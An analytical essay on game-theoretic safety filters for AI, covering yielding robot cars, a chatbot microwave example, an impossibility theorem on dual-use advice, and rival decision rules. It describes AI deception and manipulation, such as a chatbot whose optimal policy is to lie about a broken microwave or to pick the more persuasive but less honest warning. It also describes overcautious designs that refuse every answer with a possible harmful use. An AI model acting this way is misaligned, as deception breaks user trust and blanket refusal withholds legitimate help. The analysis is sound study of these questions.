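The result doesn't contradict the safety game's guarantee. Crashes in this simulation happen when a car drifts onto the gravel verge at speed, not when the two cars hit each other. If D(z) includes drivers who push ahead, a guarantee against collisions holds however many drivers do so. The danger comes from what the guarantee leaves out, such as the gravel or a driver who cuts in harder than the assumed limit. If yielding teaches people to drive more aggressively, and cases outside the guarantee rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, more people are at risk even though the theorem is still true.

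The evidence that people exploit cautious machines is mixed. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that people generally cooperate less with AI agents than with other people, but this exploitation does not appear in every culture. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 people each cross the path of a real vehicle 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and sometimes refused to give way, so the experiment didn't test a vehicle that always yields. An operator on board made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive if no operator had been there to protect them.

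Waymo has made its driverless taxis less deferential. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the journalist Katherine Bindley recalls that the early cars would always let the other driver go first at a four-way stop. The company has since made them "confidently assertive", on the grounds that a car that is too passive can disrupt traffic. Waymo reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but this figure doesn't separate the cars' behaviour before the change from their behaviour after it.

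### When the protected person is the opponent

The safety game treats the user as both the person to protect and the opponent. Removing one of the user's allowable actions cannot lower V, so a system that maximises V has an incentive to limit what the user can do.

The microwave game can show this. Take the version in which the child may ignore the specific instruction and an adult is at home, so that V(S) = 1 and the best choice is to send the child to the adult. Now give the chatbot another option, which is to tell the child, falsely, that the microwave is broken. The food stays cold and nobody gets hurt, so the designer gives this outcome a margin of 2. Then

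V(S) = min{ 3, max{−1, −1, 1, 2} } = 2,

and the optimal policy is to lie. A safety filter would let the ordinary policy speak whenever that was safe. But in this version both kinds of advice are unsafe, so if the ordinary policy tries to advise the child, the filter substitutes the lie.

Bajcsy and Fisac also warn that "malicious or reckless actors" could use their framework to exploit people. They note that systems trained on user approval already learn to flatter, and that systems which plan further ahead could pursue a third party's interests at the user's expense. The mathematics doesn't prevent this, because if ℓ measured how far a customer was from cancelling a subscription, the same equation would find the policy that best kept them subscribed whatever they tried.

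They reply that a safety filter doesn't need information about which behaviours are likely. It accounts for all plausible behaviours "without distinction", which they argue makes its predictions harder to exploit for manipulation. They are right about one kind of manipulation. Suppose one sales pitch persuades 60% of people and another persuades 40%. If both buying and refusing are in the allowable set after either pitch, the analysis doesn't show which pitch works better.

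However, guarding against the worst case doesn't stop manipulation that works on everyone in the set. If every child the designer has allowed for believes the lie that the microwave is broken, then D(z) no longer includes using it, and the lie counts as effective even though the analysis uses no probabilities. The designer may also use probabilities to construct D(z), for example by excluding any response with a probability below 5%. A warning that 94% of people obey then leaves disobedience in the set, while one that 96% obey removes it. This gives the AI a reason to prefer the more persuasive warning, even if it is less honest.

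A more direct remedy is to count deception as a failure. Giving the lie a margin of −1 brings V(S) back to 1, and the chatbot sends the child to the adult. A designer could treat locking people out of their own devices in the same way, or limit how far the AI may depart from what the person chose, as the human-centred filter for racing drivers does. These rules only work if the AI can recognise when it is deceiving or pressuring someone. They also reduce the AI's options. In the case with no adult at home, the lie was the only safe action, so forbidding it leaves the chatbot with no safe action.

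### When no answer is safe

The safe set can also be empty because of what people might do with an answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. If D(z) includes every use of the reply, it includes someone making the gas on purpose, so a helpful answer has a negative value. The same problem arises for most practical knowledge, because most of it has some harmful use. Refusing can also do harm, because the person may then mix the products by accident. If the designer counts that injury, refusal has a negative value too, and the safe set is empty.

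A designer can avoid this by counting only injuries that the chatbot's own words help cause. Refusal is then safe by definition, as in the single-exchange game behind Self-RedTeam, and the chatbot will refuse every question whose answer could be used to cause harm. This changes what the system is responsible for but does not protect the person holding the two bottles.

Perhaps a sufficiently capable AI could find an answer that helps only people with good intentions. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, show how hard this is in practice. They asked a chatbot for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they claimed to be the coworker and asked what to watch out for, it described such tactics and gave sample phrases.

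They then studied the question as a game. A defender and an attacker play a single round of a zero-sum game, and an AI gives advice that both can read. Their main theorem says that three conditions can't all hold:

1. In every game, the advice is enough for the defender to work out an optimal strategy.
2. In at least one game, the advice is not enough for the attacker to work out an optimal strategy.
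3. Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

In a large game, finding the defender's strategy from scratch may be hard, but once it is known, the attacker's strategy follows from a set of linear equations. For example, a guard can watch either the north or the south door of a warehouse. A burglar causes a loss of 1 by entering through an unwatched north door and 3 through an unwatched south door. The AI advises the guard to watch the north door a quarter of the time, which makes the average loss 0.75 whichever door the burglar tries. The burglar, who reads the same advice, can look for the mix of attacks that makes the average loss equal whichever door the guard watches. If q is the chance of attacking the north door, this means 3(1 − q) = q, so q = ¾.

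The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve linear equations and any problem the defender can solve. It excludes certain degenerate games, in which those equations might not have a unique solution. The attacker needs the AI's advice only if solving a whole game is harder, in a technical sense, than solving linear equations, which computer scientists conjecture but have not proved.

The result is narrower than its title suggests, because it concerns what the attacker can calculate, not how much damage follows. A guard who follows the advice loses 0.75 on average even if the burglar has read it too, so the extra danger is to guards who don't follow it. The theorem also doesn't cover advice that is slightly less than fully helpful. Mattsson and colleagues give an example with four equally likely situations, two in which information lets the defender win and two in which it lets the attacker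 win. Revealing the situation every time leaves the defender's chance of winning at ½, while revealing it only in the first two raises that chance to ¾.

The third condition is the easiest to relax. A developer can vet users before giving them access, or the AI can ask a question that a defender could answer easily and an attacker could not. In the safety game, the answer changes z, and D(z) may then exclude the attack. But attackers can invent answers, so asking works only if the AI can check the answers or if attackers would lose more than they gain by lying.

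### Five other ways to choose

When no answer is safe, the designer needs another rule for choosing. Suppose the chatbot in the cleaning-products example has four options: explain fully, give a short warning never to mix cleaners, refuse, or first ask which products the person has and then advise on those. The table gives invented injury rates per 100,000 conversations. The last three columns average the rates for different shares of malicious users. The row for asking first assumes that malicious users lie successfully.

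| Reply | Ordinary user | Malicious user | 0.1% malicious | 1% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain fully | 1 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 200.8 |
| Ask first | 2 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 201.6 |
| Short warning | 5 | 300 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 64.0 |
| Refuse | 20 | 200 | 20.2 | 21.8 | 56.0 |

An injury can follow any of the four replies, so if an injury has a margin of −1, all four have a value of −1 and the safety game gives no basis for choosing between them.

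*Expected harm* uses the designer's best estimate of the share of malicious users. If the estimate is 1%, the short warning causes the fewest injuries, 8.0. The choice is sensitive to the estimate, because below about 0.6% the full explanation causes fewer injuries than the short warning.

Under *a cap on the probability of failure*, the chatbot gives the most useful reply whose risk is within a set limit. With a limit of 15 injuries per 100,000 and the same 1% estimate, only refusal exceeds the limit, so the chatbot explains fully. This causes three more injuries per 100,000 than the short warning would, because the rule ignores differences below the limit.

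*The worst case over probability models* suits a designer who knows only that the share is between 0.1% and 20%. Each reply has its highest injury rate when the share is 20%, and refusing has the lowest rate there, so the chatbot refuses. It would refuse even if the true share were probably close to 0.1%, where refusing causes ten times as many injuries as explaining.

*Minimax regret* uses the same range but compares each reply with the best reply at each share. If the share is 0.1%, refusing causes 18.2 more injuries than explaining fully. If it is 20%, the short warning causes 8 more than refusing, and explaining fully causes about 145 more than refusing. The short warning has the smallest maximum regret, at 8 extra injuries.

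The last alternative is a *general-sum game*, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss and people have goals of their own. Suppose a full explanation is worth 5 points to a malicious user and a web search is worth 2, but inventing a convincing story takes effort worth 4 points. Lying to the chatbot then yields a net gain of only 1 point, so if the chatbot asks a question, a malicious user leaves and searches the web instead. The injury rate for malicious users falls to 200, as it does after a refusal. With 1% malicious users, asking first now leads to 4.0 injuries per 100,000, the lowest rate of all.

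| Rule | Reply | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Safety game | None is safe | Which behaviours are possible |
| Expected harm | Short warning | Injury rates and the share of malicious users |
| Cap on probability | Explain fully | The same, plus an acceptable limit and how useful each reply is |
| Worst case over models | Refuse | Injury rates and a range for the share |
| Minimax regret | Short warning | The same, plus a complete list of possible replies |
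| General-sum game | Ask first | Injury rates, the share, and what each kind of user wants |

Using a general-sum game gives the best reply in this example, but it requires the most knowledge. If telling a convincing story lowers a malicious user's score by less than 3 points, malicious users will lie, and the injury rate for asking first will triple to 12.0, which is higher than the rate for the short warning. Mattsson and colleagues also describe a general-sum game in which a well-meaning AI harms the defender. The AI announces when the defender is strong, so attackers take its silence as a sign of weakness, and the defender's average score falls from 2 to −3.5.

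People's goals are also hard to measure. Soni and Fox programmed their vehicle to assume that a pedestrian would give up 100 seconds to avoid a collision. The figure that best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour was 3 seconds, probably in part because they trusted the operator to stop and because the model counted a near miss as a collision. The model also requires the vehicle to keep some chance of not yielding, since pedestrians would otherwise have no reason to let it pass. Soni and Fox suggest that coming uncomfortably close might be enough of a threat, but a safety game that treated coming so close as a failure would forbid it.
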